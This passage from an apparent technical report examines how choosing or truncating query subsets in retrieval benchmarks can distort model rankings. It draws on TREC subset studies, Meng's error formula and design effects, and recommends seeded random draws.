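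The way developers choose the remaining documents can also introduce bias. If they use a few existing models to pick hard negatives, the collection will contain the documents that those models wrongly rank highly. A new model that makes different mistakes may score higher because the collection lacks the documents it would have wrongly ranked first. Filling the collection with the first documents in the file avoids favouring any model in this way, but most of those documents are easy to reject. Tateno lists adding more hard negatives as future work.

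Isolating the effect of fewer queries requires keeping the whole collection, scoring every model once on all the queries, and recalculating the ranking on many random subsets of those scores. *Rank-Deviation Quality* did this for 12 rerankers, but the checks on MMTEB and HAKARI-Bench did not. Tateno used a single version of each small dataset and did not measure how much the ranking would change with another draw of queries. By the formula, with σ = 0.25, the gap between two models on a benchmark of NanoBEIR's size would typically differ by roughly 1.4 points between one random draw of 650 queries and another.

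## How much does it matter which queries are kept?

Which queries an evaluator keeps can matter more than how many. On a TREC collection with 50 topics, researchers found six topics that predict the systems' average scores as well as 22 random ones do. They also found a set of 40 that predicts the averages less well than those six. They could identify the six only because they already had every system's score on all 50. Similar searches through a larger query set have found subsets of 200 queries that rank systems largely backwards, although a random draw would almost never produce one.

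### Best, average and worst subsets

Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009), in *A few good topics*, used the results of TREC-8, a 1999 campaign with 50 topics and 129 submitted runs. They dropped the weakest quarter of the runs, leaving 96. For each run, they computed the mean of its average precision over all 50 topics and treated that as its true score.

They averaged each run's scores over a subset of topics, then calculated the linear correlation between the 96 subset averages and the 96 true scores. Linear correlation uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, and it is 1 when plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line. For each subset size, they looked for the subsets with the highest and lowest correlation. They also calculated the mean correlation over all subsets of that size, which is the expected correlation for a subset drawn at random.

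Reaching a correlation of 0.95 took 6 topics with the best subset, 22 on average, and 41 with the worst. So an evaluator who left out just ten topics could fall short of 0.95 if they were the worst ten to leave out.

A linear correlation of 0.95 is a looser standard than the usual Kendall's τ threshold of 0.90. According to Roitero and colleagues, the best 6 topics, or an average set of 22, correspond to a τ of only about 0.8 on the same data. The 22 topics are also 44% of the full set, which raises their agreement with it (the finite population correction). In larger collections, 22 random topics agree less well with the full set.

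Checking every subset soon becomes impractical as subsets get larger, since 50 topics have about two trillion subsets of 15. Checking all the subsets of 12 took around 20 days with Kendall's τ as the measure of agreement. For sizes from 11 to 40, Guiver and colleagues therefore started from the best subset of the previous size and considered only sets that differed from it by at most three topics. They tested this shortcut on halves of the topic set, where they could check every subset. For average precision, the subsets it produced scored at most 1.2% of the score range below the true best.

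The gaps between the best, average and worst subsets were similar for four measures of retrieval quality and three measures of agreement. They also appeared in data from NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation campaigns, but those results were noisier.

### Is the best subset just lucky?

There are nearly 16 million ways to choose 6 topics out of 50. Even if no topic were more informative than any other, the correlations would vary by chance, and the highest would look excellent. The researchers are overfitting, because they choose a subset that fits one set of results and then judge it by the same results. If its high correlation were due only to luck, the chosen subset would do no better than an average one on new data.

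Guiver and colleagues first tested this by randomly dividing the runs into two groups of 48. They chose the best topics using one group and tried them on the other, where those topics beat the average subset in almost every case. But research groups often submit several versions of one system, so near-copies could end up in both groups of runs.

They then split the topics instead into two sets of 25 and used subsets of one set to predict the runs' averages on the other. The best subsets always beat the average ones, most clearly at very small sizes and only slightly at larger ones. The single best topic gave a correlation above 0.75, while random selection needed nine topics to reach that level. This suggests that a good choice carries over to new topics, but the test used the same 96 runs throughout, so it can't show that the choice works for new systems.

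Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, describes two later studies that tested topic subsets on new systems. In 2011 Robertson tested topics chosen with TREC runs on runs from many configurations of Terrier, a search engine built for research. He found it hard to establish that a good subset stays good, and doubted that anyone could identify subsets suitable for evaluation in general. Berto, Mizzaro and Robertson were somewhat more optimistic in 2013. They found that many good subsets exist, and that although the best one did not generalize to a new group of systems, some of the next best might under certain conditions.

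Luck therefore explains only part of the best subsets' advantage. A chosen subset can beat a random one when the new systems resemble those used to choose it. These studies give little reason to expect the same for a new type of system, such as an embedding model tested on topics chosen with keyword models.

All of them also need complete results to choose queries, so they save no work on the first evaluation. Guiver and colleagues suggest that organizers could publish a small official subset after a campaign, mainly for later experiments in which every topic requires human effort.

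### Good topics work as a team

Guiver and colleagues found that bad topics were easier to recognize than good ones. They compared the worst subset of each size with the worst subset one topic larger, and did the same for the best subsets. On a scale where 100% means that the larger subset keeps every topic, the worst subsets averaged 93% and the best averaged 86%. In one half of the topic set, the best subset of 9 topics and the best subset of 10 had no topic in common.

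Some topics appeared in both the best and the worst subsets. Topic 402 was in three of the ten best subsets of 12 topics and in six of the ten worst. Guiver and colleagues suggest that good topics complement each other. For example, a topic that favours keyword models is misleading on its own but can be useful alongside one that favours the opposite kind. They add that it may be easier to decide reliably which topics to reject than which to select.

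Roitero and colleagues tried to choose varied subsets by grouping topics on which the systems' scores were similar and taking one topic from each group. They tested many grouping methods and did no better than random selection. Results improved slightly when they first compressed each topic's scores into three to five numbers. The gain may have been small because the largest group usually contained 75–90% of the topics. Those topics largely determine the full ranking, but taking one topic per group gives them no more weight than a tiny group of unusual topics.

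### Worst subsets of larger query sets

Having only 50 topics limits how extreme a subset can be, because any large subset contains most of them. Roitero and colleagues extended the search to collections of 149 topics (49 runs), 249 topics (82 runs) and 1,153 topics (26 runs). The largest came from the 2007 Million Query Track.

They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a varied population of subsets and repeatedly creates new ones from the most promising. To create a new subset, it takes either the topics two subsets share or all the topics in both, then adds or removes a few at random. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the true extremes, so even worse subsets could exist. The table shows Kendall's τ between the full ranking and the ranking on some of the worst subsets they found.

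| Topics in the subset | Full set of 149 | Full set of 249 | Full set of 1,153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| 200 | – | 0.66 | −0.77 |
| 250 | – | – | −0.68 |

In the largest collection, τ was about 0 for the worst subset of around 500 topics, and only 0.5 for the worst subset of around 900. An evaluator could therefore, in principle, run nearly 80% of the queries and still put a quarter of system pairs in the wrong order. The best subsets also became more extreme as the full set grew, needing a smaller share of the topics to reach a given τ.

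A larger collection gives the algorithm more topics to choose from. The 1,153-topic collection also had the fewest runs, and 26 runs are easier to reorder than 82. The topics don't need to be unusual. When the researchers generated random scores for 50 runs and 1,000 topics, they still found subsets of about 750 topics that ranked the runs almost in reverse.

In the real data, the worst subsets contained many topics with low scores. Averaged over all subset sizes in the largest collection, the mean score was 0.049 on the worst subsets and 0.148 on the best, compared with about 0.24 on the full set. When most runs score close to zero on a topic, a generally weak run can come first by finding one relevant document, so a subset of such topics can produce a ranking that hardly resembles the full one. Low scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because on the 149-topic collection the mean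 score was almost the same on the worst subsets (0.263) as on the best (0.277).

In the two larger collections, the best and worst subsets of 100 topics shared about 40 topics, so the other 60 made the difference between a nearly correct ranking and a useless one. Two random subsets of 100 would also share about 40 topics in the 249-topic collection, but only about 9 in the 1,153-topic collection. The overlap in the 1,153-topic collection is therefore far above chance, although it could be a by-product of the search method.

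### What the worst case proves

The worst subsets show how wrong a ranking can be, even if an error that large is unlikely. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.10 on 600 queries and loses by 0.10 on the other 400, so A leads by 0.02 overall. Someone who wanted B to win could keep all 400 queries that B wins and 399 of those that A wins, and B would lead on average over those 799. If 400 queries were chosen at random instead, B would lead less than once in ten million draws.

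Size gives a firm guarantee only when the evaluator drops very few queries. No subset can reverse the order of two models if

share of queries dropped < A's overall lead / A's largest lead on any one query

In the example, this is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. On real benchmarks, one model can score 1 on a query where the other scores 0, which lowers the limit to 2% for the same overall lead. Keeping 900 of 1,000 queries therefore does not guarantee that two models 0.02 apart stay in the same order, unless we know something about how the evaluator chose the 900.

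Random selection makes an extremely misleading subset very unlikely. Roitero and colleagues drew a million random subsets of each size. For subsets of 250 topics from the largest collection, the worst 1% had an average τ of about 0.75, while the worst subset found by the algorithm had −0.68. The number of possible subsets of that size has about 260 digits, so a random draw has practically no chance of hitting one so extreme. But a small random subset can still give a poor ranking by chance. On the 249-topic collection, the worst 1% of random 45-topic subsets had an average τ below 0.6.

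Neither result predicts how well a subset can be used to rank models if the subset is neither random nor deliberately bad, such as the first queries in a file. It could be nearly as good as a random subset or much worse, depending on whether the rule for keeping queries is related to the differences between the models, for example by keeping mostly queries that favour one of them.

Roitero and colleagues go further and suggest that all test collections are suspect, because their topics might be completely uncorrelated with the population of all possible topics. This is possible, just as a subset of 500 can have a τ of 0, but it is very unlikely for a large collection if its topics are a random sample of that population. They also point out that TREC topics are typically not a random sample, which is a stronger reason for concern.

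### Small subsets miss real differences

A subset can rank systems correctly and still be too small to show that the differences between them are statistically significant. Roitero and colleagues compared every pair of runs with a t test, once on the full set of queries and once on a subset. On the full sets, 55–70% of the pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons.

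The most common error on a subset was missing a difference that was significant on the full set. Few differences were significant only on the subset. The best subsets missed fewer differences than random ones, but the advantage was small in the largest collection. This comparison is rough because it used only one random subset of each size.

Choosing queries well can keep the mean differences between models close to their true values, but it doesn't restore the statistical power lost by using fewer queries. If 250 queries have an 80% chance of detecting a certain gap, 50 random queries have only about a 24% chance. Using Sakai's method, Roitero and colleagues calculated that detecting a gap of 0.05 in mean average precision takes 225 to 373 queries, depending on the collection. Three of their four full sets had fewer than that.

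The worst subsets produced a more dangerous error, in which the subset and the full set both gave significant results but favoured opposite systems. With the worst 250 topics from the largest collection, such contradictions were more common than significant results that agreed with the full set. The t test assumes that the queries are a random sample, so a small p-value doesn't rule out that they were selected to favour one system.

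### Query types and difficulty

An evaluator could also change the mix of queries on purpose, and there is some evidence that this makes systems easier to tell apart. In *If I Had a Million Queries*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues studied 25 runs on 784 queries from the 2008 Million Query Track. They classified a query as long if it had more than five words, and as "govheavy" if users had clicked on more than three .gov pages after entering it. The documents were all from US government websites, so these clicks were a rough sign that the collection suited the query. About half of the queries were long, and about half were govheavy.

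For samples of 64 queries, they varied the share of govheavy queries and calculated how much of the variance in the results came from real differences between systems. The track used two methods of judging and scoring, statAP and MTC. The proportion was highest when 56% of the queries were govheavy under statAP, and when 59% were under MTC. Query length made no clear difference.

They then simulated how much assessor time the judging would take. When 75% of the queries were long and 75% were govheavy, the average τ between the resulting ranking and the ranking on all the queries reached 0.90 after a little over 4 hours, compared with 9 hours for the ordinary mix. This result is the main support for their claim that a biased sample may separate systems better.

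The evidence for the claim is fairly weak. A share of 56–59% is close to the 50% in the full set, and the researchers describe the advantage of long queries as not significant. Individual samples also varied a lot, with τ ranging from 0.84 to 0.96 even when the average was 0.90. Still, the preference for govheavy queries is plausible. Assessors judged 24% of the documents for these queries relevant, against 15% for the others, so they probably include fewer queries on which every system scores zero, which are useless for ranking.

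A query sample that separates two systems more clearly can still favor the one that is worse for users. Suppose an embedding model leads a keyword model by 0.04 on long queries and trails it by 0.02 on short ones. In an equal mix it leads by 0.01, and detecting that lead takes about 4,900 queries if σ is 0.25. If three quarters of the queries are long, its lead grows to 0.025 and about 790 queries are enough. But if 80% of users' searches are short, the keyword model is better for them by 0.008. The sample of mostly long queries would then give the wrong ranking, with fewer queries and more apparent certainty than the equal mix.

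In the following year's track, described in *Million Query Track 2009 Overview* (Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues, 2009), assessors assigned each query to one of six purposes, such as finding a particular website, getting a short answer or collecting advice. About 43% of the queries called for something specific, and the other 57% were more open-ended. The organizers also labelled queries as hard, medium or easy according to the runs' average score, so these labels were available only after judging. The hard class included every query for which assessors had found no relevant documents. Roitero and colleagues report that dividing the queries by purpose made little difference, and that combinations of hard, medium and easy queries led to conclusions similar to those of the earlier work on subsets.

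The subject of the queries can matter more. In *Topic‐sensitive search engine evaluation*, Dai and Davison (2011) reweighted the queries from two TREC tasks to match the mix of subjects in three real sources. The systems' rankings became quite different, even though the mixes weren't chosen to change them. They also found that a search engine tends to perform similarly on queries about the same subject, so adding or removing many queries on one subject can shift its average score in a consistent direction.

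## What can go wrong when only the first queries are kept?

Truncation can put models in the wrong order when the first queries in a file differ from the rest in ways that favor some models. In a shuffled file, the first 1,000 queries are as good as any other random 1,000. If the file is sorted by subject or year, they may be only as informative as a few hundred random queries, and the usual confidence interval does not reflect this loss.

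Evaluators can easily truncate a query set without noticing. In Python, `queries[:500]` keeps the first 500 entries of a list, and the Unix command `head -n 500` does the same with the lines of a file. An option called "limit" in an evaluation tool may also work this way. Comparing the identifiers of the kept queries with those at the start of the file shows whether only the first queries were kept.

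### How query files come to be ordered

The order of a query file is usually a by-product of how people built the dataset.

| Order | How it arises | What the first queries may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Writers produced several questions per article | Many questions about a few articles |
| Subject | Developers collected one category at a time | One or two subjects |
| Date | Queries came from a log or a yearly campaign | The oldest queries |
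| Language | Developers joined one file per language | A single language |
| Difficulty | Someone sorted the queries by score or length | Only easy queries, or only hard ones |
| Identifier | Software sorted the file by its labels | Whatever the labels encode, such as a subject or year |

ArguAna shows how strong the effect can be. Its queries are arguments from debates, and the task is to find the counterargument. Each query's identifier contains the subject, a code for the debate, the side taken and a number. HAKARI-Bench's small version has 199 of the 1,406 queries, and the first 100 of them come from 13 debates, with 46 queries about the environment and 54 about health. They appear in nearly unbroken runs of five to ten arguments from the same debate. A random seventh of the file would contain only one or two arguments from a typical debate, so these queries almost certainly come from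 a continuous stretch of it. Tateno's limit of 200 queries per task therefore seems to have truncated the file.

The first 50 ArguAna queries in HAKARI-Bench's version cover seven debates on two subjects, while the 50 in *NanoBEIR en*, the English NanoBEIR dataset, come from more than 40 debates on 14 subjects. The first ten queries in *NanoBEIR en* already cover eight subjects.

It is unclear whether this changes how models rank on ArguAna. The two versions have different document collections, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of the queries. HAKARI-Bench's high correlation with MTEB v2 is based on ten tasks, including ArguAna, so it could be high even if the ranking on ArguAna is distorted.

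NeuCLIRBench combines three years of a TREC track on searching across languages, and its query numbers follow the year and the way people wrote the queries. Lawrie and colleagues explain that for queries 0 to 199, a single bilingual writer searched the collection with BM25 and kept a topic if 1 to 20 of the top 30 results were relevant. For queries 300 to 399, pairs of writers used the neural model ColBERT-X, because counting the relevant BM25 results had not reliably identified topics with too many relevant documents.

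Every early topic had at least one relevant document that BM25 could find, but later topics might not. Keeping only the early topics might therefore give keyword models an advantage, although Lawrie and colleagues do not test this. Each submitted run also contributed fewer documents for judging in the first year (its top 25 or 50) than in the third (its top 50 or 100), so a new model is more likely to retrieve unlabelled documents on the early topics.

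### How large an error can truncation cause?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of any subset average, whether or not the subset is random. Let R be 1 for a query that the evaluator keeps and 0 for one that the evaluator drops, and let G be the paired difference between two models on that query. The average of R over all N queries is n/N, and the subset's mean difference is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the full-set mean leaves

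error = covariance of R and G / (n/N)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)), so the formula becomes

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where r is the correlation between being kept and the paired difference, and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences on the full set. A positive r means that the kept queries favour the first model. The formula needs no assumption about how the evaluator chose the subset, because it only rearranges the definition of the error.

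Suppose the file has 10,000 queries, the evaluator keeps the first 1,000, σ is 0.25 and r is 0.02. The error is 0.02 × √9 × 0.25 = 0.015. A random subset of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.0075, half as much. To find how many random queries would typically give an error of 0.015, set the squared standard error for k queries equal to 0.015²:

1/k = (0.015/0.25)² + 1/10,000 = 0.0037

This gives k = 270, so the evaluator has run 1,000 queries for the accuracy of 270.

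Even a correlation of 0.02 can change which of two models ranks higher. Here it means that the first model's lead is 0.017 larger on the first 1,000 queries than on the other 9,000. If the second model is 0.01 ahead on the full set, the first model is 0.005 ahead on the first 1,000.

Running more queries from the front of the file helps, but less than it seems to. The next table keeps r at 0.02, although in a real file r could change with the cut-off.

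| First queries kept | Error | Standard error of a random subset | Equivalent random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 270 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 590 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 2,000 |

The error is twice the random standard error in every row because, by Meng's formula, their ratio is r × √(N − 1), which doesn't depend on n. For the same r, the ratio grows with the size of the file, N. A correlation of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.6 in a file of 1,000 queries and 6.3 in a file of 100,000. In a random subset, r typically has a size of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.01 for 10,000 queries and shrinks as the file grows. When the order of the file decides which queries stay, r need not shrink.

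Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between reporting a vote for Donald Trump and being in the data was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, estimate his vote share only as well as a random sample of about 400. Query files are much smaller than electorates, so a correlation of that size would do little harm in most of them.

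### Queries that come in groups

Even if the front of a file favours no model in particular, truncation loses information when related queries stand together. If the paired differences within a group of m queries correlate at ρ, keeping whole groups multiplies the variance of the mean difference by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The sum of m independent differences has variance mσ². If the differences are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance becomes mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

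If a file contains 20 queries about each of 500 articles, grouped by article, the first 1,000 queries cover only 50 articles. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so these queries carry as much information about future queries as 1,000/2.9, or about 345, independent ones. A random 1,000 would contain about two queries per article on average and reach about 440 of the 500 articles. Its design effect would be about 1.19, making it equivalent to about 840 independent queries.

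When groups differ in size, m is the group size averaged over queries. For the first 50 queries in HAKARI-Bench's ArguAna, m is 7.7. If ρ is again 0.1, those 50 are equivalent to about 30 independent queries, while NanoBEIR's 50 are equivalent to 49. Nobody seems to have published ρ for ArguAna, so these figures only illustrate the difference between the two selections.

Grouping also makes a correlation of 0.02 more plausible. Meng shows that the design effect equals N − 1 times the average of r². In the file of 500 articles, a design effect of 2.9 therefore corresponds to a typical r of √(2.9/9,999) = 0.017, even if the articles are in random order. The correlation can easily be larger if the file also moves from one kind of query to another.

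### Why the confidence interval gives no warning

A confidence interval measures how much the paired differences vary among the kept queries and contains no information about the dropped ones. R, which marks whether a query was kept, equals 1 for every kept query, so nobody can calculate r, its correlation with the paired differences, from those queries alone. Meng adds that if the sample were enough to calculate r, the evaluator could use the formula to find the exact error and would know the full-set result without running the rest. The bootstrap has the same limitation because it resamples only the kept queries.

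If r is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the difference between the models on the first 1,000 queries is off by 0.0375 in the first model's favour. If the second model is really ahead by 0.01, the truncated run shows the first model ahead by 0.0275, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.043. A t test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 in favour of the worse model.

Adding queries from the same part of the file narrows the interval around the wrong value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Allowing for groups of related queries improves the interval by widening it, but doesn't move its centre.

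### When the bias cancels and when it changes the order

If the first queries are easier for all models by the same amount, every score rises and the gaps between models stay the same. When two models are compared, r in Meng's formula is calculated from the difference between their scores on each query, so it is zero in this case, even though it would be large for either model's own score. Unrepresentative first queries therefore distort published scores more often than rankings. Rankings are at risk when models differ in which queries they handle well.

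In this invented example, the first 2,000 of 10,000 queries are product names and the rest are full questions.

| Model | First 2,000 queries | Other 8,000 queries | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword model | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.444 |
| Embedding model A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.520 |
| Embedding model B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.490 |

Keeping only the first 2,000 queries inflates the scores of both embedding models but preserves their order and the gap between them, because A leads B by 0.03 on both kinds of query. It also ranks the keyword model first when it should be last. The first 2,000 queries are therefore enough for choosing between A and B, but not for deciding whether to replace keyword search.

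Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, expresses this as a weighted average. If W is the share of queries that the evaluator drops,

gap on all queries = (1 − W) × gap on kept queries + W × gap on dropped queries

For the keyword model and model A, this is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.076, which matches the last column. The identity holds for any measure that averages over queries, including nDCG@10 and reciprocal rank. It is also consistent with Meng's formula, because the truncation error is W times the difference between the two gaps.

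The model that trails on the kept queries comes out ahead on the full set if it leads on the dropped ones by more than (1 − W)/W times the gap on the kept ones, where W is the share of queries dropped. When an evaluator keeps a tenth of the queries, that fraction is one ninth, so a lead of 0.018 on the first 1,000 of 10,000 queries disappears if the other model is 0.002 ahead on the remaining 9,000. If an evaluator drops more than half of the queries and knows nothing about them, no lead on the kept ones can guarantee the order on the full set.

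If one model clearly leads on a random subset of the queries, the ranking is unlikely to reverse on the full set. If the subset contains only the first queries, a clear lead can be trusted only as far as there is reason to think those queries resemble the rest.

### Queries dropped by a rule

Benchmark developers also remove queries before anyone else sees the file, and the same calculation applies. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, two of them for retrieval. The TREC Deep Learning track released 200 queries in 2019 but scored systems in its passage task on only 43 of them, so W is 0.785. In 2020 it used 54 of 200, so W is 0.73.

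The 43 queries had passed two filters, so they were not a random sample. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIST first scored the submitted document rankings against the sparse MS MARCO labels. A query was eligible only if the median reciprocal rank across runs was above 0 and no higher than 0.5. This excluded queries on which most runs ranked the labelled document first and those on which most runs missed it. NIST chose 52 queries to judge, then kept only those with at least three relevant documents and with fewer than 60% of the judged documents relevant. In the passage task, six queries were dropped because they had too many relevant passages and three because they had too few.

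These rules were reasonable because queries on which nearly every run gets the same score do little to separate systems, and a query with hundreds of relevant passages takes too much work to judge properly. But the resulting ranking reflects how systems perform on queries of moderate difficulty with a manageable number of relevant passages.

Li's identity can be applied to the published passage results, where the best run scored 0.765 on nDCG@10 and the best traditional run scored 0.556. To lead over all 200 queries, the traditional run would have to be ahead by more than 0.057 on the 157 that TREC left out, which is hard to believe given how far behind it was on the queries that were kept. The best run from a different research group scored 0.742 and would only need to be 0.006 ahead on the missing queries to overtake the best run.

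Li did not measure what happened on those 157 queries. The sparse labels cover them, so researchers could compare the runs' reciprocal ranks there as a rough check. Li did test the effect of a fixed rule in another task, predicting missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. That rule had removed candidate answers rather than queries. When Li restored the answers, one of 15 pairs of models changed order on one measure, but not on reciprocal rank.

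Using the competing systems' own results to choose queries can create a further bias. Li tested this on coding tasks, with a rule that kept a task only if fewer than half of a panel of models solved it. Being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score on the remaining tasks by about 4 points, because its own successes helped to remove tasks it could solve. With 96 models on the panel, the drop was 0.4 points. NIST's upper limit of 0.5 could also lower the scores of the systems used to choose the queries, but its lower limit has the opposite effect, and Li does not estimate the net effect for TREC.

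For NeuCLIRBench's searches in a single document language, Lawrie and colleagues removed topics with fewer than three relevant documents because such topics can make systems harder to distinguish statistically. This removed 16 Chinese, 27 Persian and 16 Russian topics, leaving about 150 per language.

Such a rule can affect one part of a file more than another. *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) reports that NIST's assessors wrote 14 of the problematic topics, 12 of which had too many relevant documents. The track's coordinators wrote 11, of which only one had too many and just over half had three or fewer. In NeuCLIRBench, the assessors' topics from that year have lower numbers than the coordinators'. A maximum number of relevant documents would therefore remove more of the earlier topics, and a minimum would remove more of the later ones. Truncating the file afterwards would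 add a second selection.

### Queries in date order

In a file sorted by date, the first queries are the oldest, and users' searches change over time. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with real queries from the French search engine Qwant. Research teams could train their systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023. The organizers then compared the systems on six monthly sets from March to August 2023. The relevance labels came from a statistical model of users' clicks.

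The top three approaches stayed broadly the same over the six months, but one team's system overtook the organizers' baseline in the later months. An evaluator using only the first month's queries could therefore have picked a different winner from one using the last month's.

The baseline, qrel-boost, may have lost its lead because it relied on older relevance labels. Other teams in the same evaluation used that term for promoting documents that earlier months' labels had marked as relevant. Such promotion would help less as queries and documents change. A comparison between two ordinary embedding models might be less sensitive to the date.

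The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the queries, because Qwant's documents also changed from month to month, and collections further apart in time overlapped less. In a benchmark with a fixed collection, only the queries would differ between the start and the end of the file, so the changes could be smaller. Still, a company that tests models on the oldest part of its search log is measuring how well they would have served its users at that time.

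### When truncation does no harm

Truncation has practical advantages. Two teams that keep the first 500 queries of the same file get the same 500 without exchanging a list or a random seed. The first 100 are part of the first 500, so a team can extend an earlier run without repeating any of it. Truncation also works on files that are too large to load, because a program can stop reading after n lines.

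Keeping only the first n queries introduces no bias if the file has been shuffled, because they are then a random subset. The usual formulas give their standard error and swap probability. NanoBEIR's ArguAna queries appear to be in mixed order, so a quick test on the first 20 would cover many subjects. The shuffle must not depend on the queries' content or on any model's scores. Reshuffling until the first queries give a desired result would reintroduce bias.

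Truncation is also harmless for detecting software errors. If yesterday's version of a model scored 0.52 on the first 200 queries and today's scores 0.05, something has broken, regardless of what those queries are about. A small decline is harder to interpret, because a change could hurt one kind of query and help another kind that was left out.

Keeping only the first queries of an ordered file may be safe for ranking if the order is unrelated to how the models differ. But this depends on which models are compared. An order that makes no difference to five similar embedding models may matter if someone adds a keyword model.

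### What researchers have measured

There seem to be few direct measurements of truncation bias in retrieval. Experiments by Guiver, Roitero and their colleagues compared the best, worst and random subsets of topics, but not the first n topics in file order.

Rassin and colleagues measured a related bias in relevance labels. When they chose each query's single labelled passage at random, the ranking of systems agreed with the ranking on the full labels at a Kendall's τ of 0.94, with 3.2% of system pairs in the wrong order. The error rate was much higher when the choice was biased. Choosing the passage with a retrieval system, a common way to save labour, gave results closer to those from biased choices than to those from random ones.

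Their experiment kept all the queries, so its error rates don't apply to truncation. But it shows that how people select part of the data can matter greatly, even when the amount stays the same. Dai and Davison's reweighting of queries by subject supports the same conclusion.

### Comparing the first n with random draws

An evaluator who has per-query scores for several models on the full set can test a particular file directly.

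1. Rank the models on the first n queries and calculate Kendall's τ with the full ranking.
2. Draw n queries at random from the same scores, rank the models again and calculate τ. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Count how many random draws give a τ as low as the first n did, or lower.

Comparing the first queries with random draws takes seconds because it reuses existing scores. Suppose the first 1,000 queries give a τ of 0.82, while 10,000 random draws average 0.96 and only 30 of them fall to 0.82 or below. Then the order of the file is almost certainly distorting the ranking. If 3,000 of the draws were that low, the first 1,000 queries would be no worse than an ordinary random subset for these models.

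The same comparison works for the gap between two models. If one leads by 0.010 on the full set and by 0.028 on the first 1,000 of 10,000 queries, the error is 0.018. With σ = 0.25, that is 2.4 times the standard error for a random draw, and only about 1.6% of random draws would be off by at least that much in either direction. Dividing 2.4 by √9,999 gives r = 0.024. When many pairs are tested, a few are likely to exceed two standard errors by chance, which is one reason to start with τ for the whole ranking.

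It also helps to compare the first n queries with the other blocks of the same size, such as the ten consecutive blocks of 1,000 in a file of 10,000. If the gap between two models varies more between blocks than between random draws, related queries are probably grouped together. If the gap rises or falls steadily through the file, the cause is more likely to be a trend in something like date or difficulty. If only the first block stands out, a later block would give a better result, but a random draw would still be safer.

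The evaluator needs full results for only a few models. Running BM25 on every query takes little compute, and so does running an embedding model whose document vectors are already on disk. They make a useful pair because they often succeed on different queries. Two versions of the same embedding model could pass the test even when the file badly distorts comparisons between other models.

Even if r is small for a varied set of tested models, it could be large for a new type of model with strengths that none of them share. An evaluator who has no full results can only compare the first n queries with the rest by subject, length, language, date and number of relevant documents. A clear difference is a reason not to trust the first n. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they are representative, because the models may differ on something that nobody recorded.

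## How should a small query set be drawn and reported?

For most evaluations, drawing queries at random is the safest way to choose a small set. Fixing the share of queries from each dataset or language can improve the draw. Choosing queries by how earlier models scored on them can give the same accuracy with fewer queries, but mainly for models that resemble the earlier ones. When researchers tested query sets chosen this way on stronger models, the sets were often much less accurate than random draws.

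### A random draw from a shuffled list

A program shuffles a list with a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed reproduces the same order, so a few lines of Python fix the draw:

```
ids = sorted(query_ids)
random.Random(2026).shuffle(ids)
subset = ids[:500]
```

Sorting the identifiers first keeps the file's original order from affecting the result. Another programming language or a later software version may shuffle differently from the same seed, so the list of identifiers is a safer record than the seed alone. As with truncation, a team can later extend the run by continuing down the list.

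The evaluation code for OpenHands, a framework for AI agents that write software, can limit a run to, say, 50 or 200 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and it always draws them with the random seed 42, according to *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

With a fixed subset, one unlucky draw affects every later comparison. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated random selection with ten seeds on three benchmarks and found that individual draws varied substantially in quality, even though random selection did well on average. A team that keeps choosing between versions of its model on the same 500 queries will also gradually fit the model to them. Drawing a fresh subset for the final comparison avoids that.

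Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that most random subsets gave scores close to those on the full benchmark, but a few were far off. These large errors occur mainly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. Testing more models doesn't average out this shared error.

This is less of a problem for ranking, because a shift shared by two models cancels when their scores are subtracted. Ling and colleagues make the simplifying assumptions that all models have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The error in the gap between two models is then proportional to √(1 − ρ). Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the shared shift about 26% larger but the error in the gap 37% smaller. A draw can therefore rank models well even if it estimates their scores poorly.

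Ling and colleagues also propose BestRand, a method for avoiding the worst draws. An evaluator runs a few cheap models, the probes, on a large random pool of items. BestRand then draws many random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. On 44 text benchmarks, this cut the average error in a model's score from 3.47 to 2.92 percentage points. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, BestRand could match the original error with about 29% fewer items, not counting the cost of running the probes.

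In retrieval, BM25 and an embedding model with stored document vectors could serve as probes. If the team fixes the rule for matching their averages before it runs the models it wants to compare, it can't reshuffle the queries until a favoured model wins. It is uncertain how much matching would help a ranking, since Ling and colleagues designed the method mainly to reduce the shared shift.

### Fixed shares per dataset, language or query type

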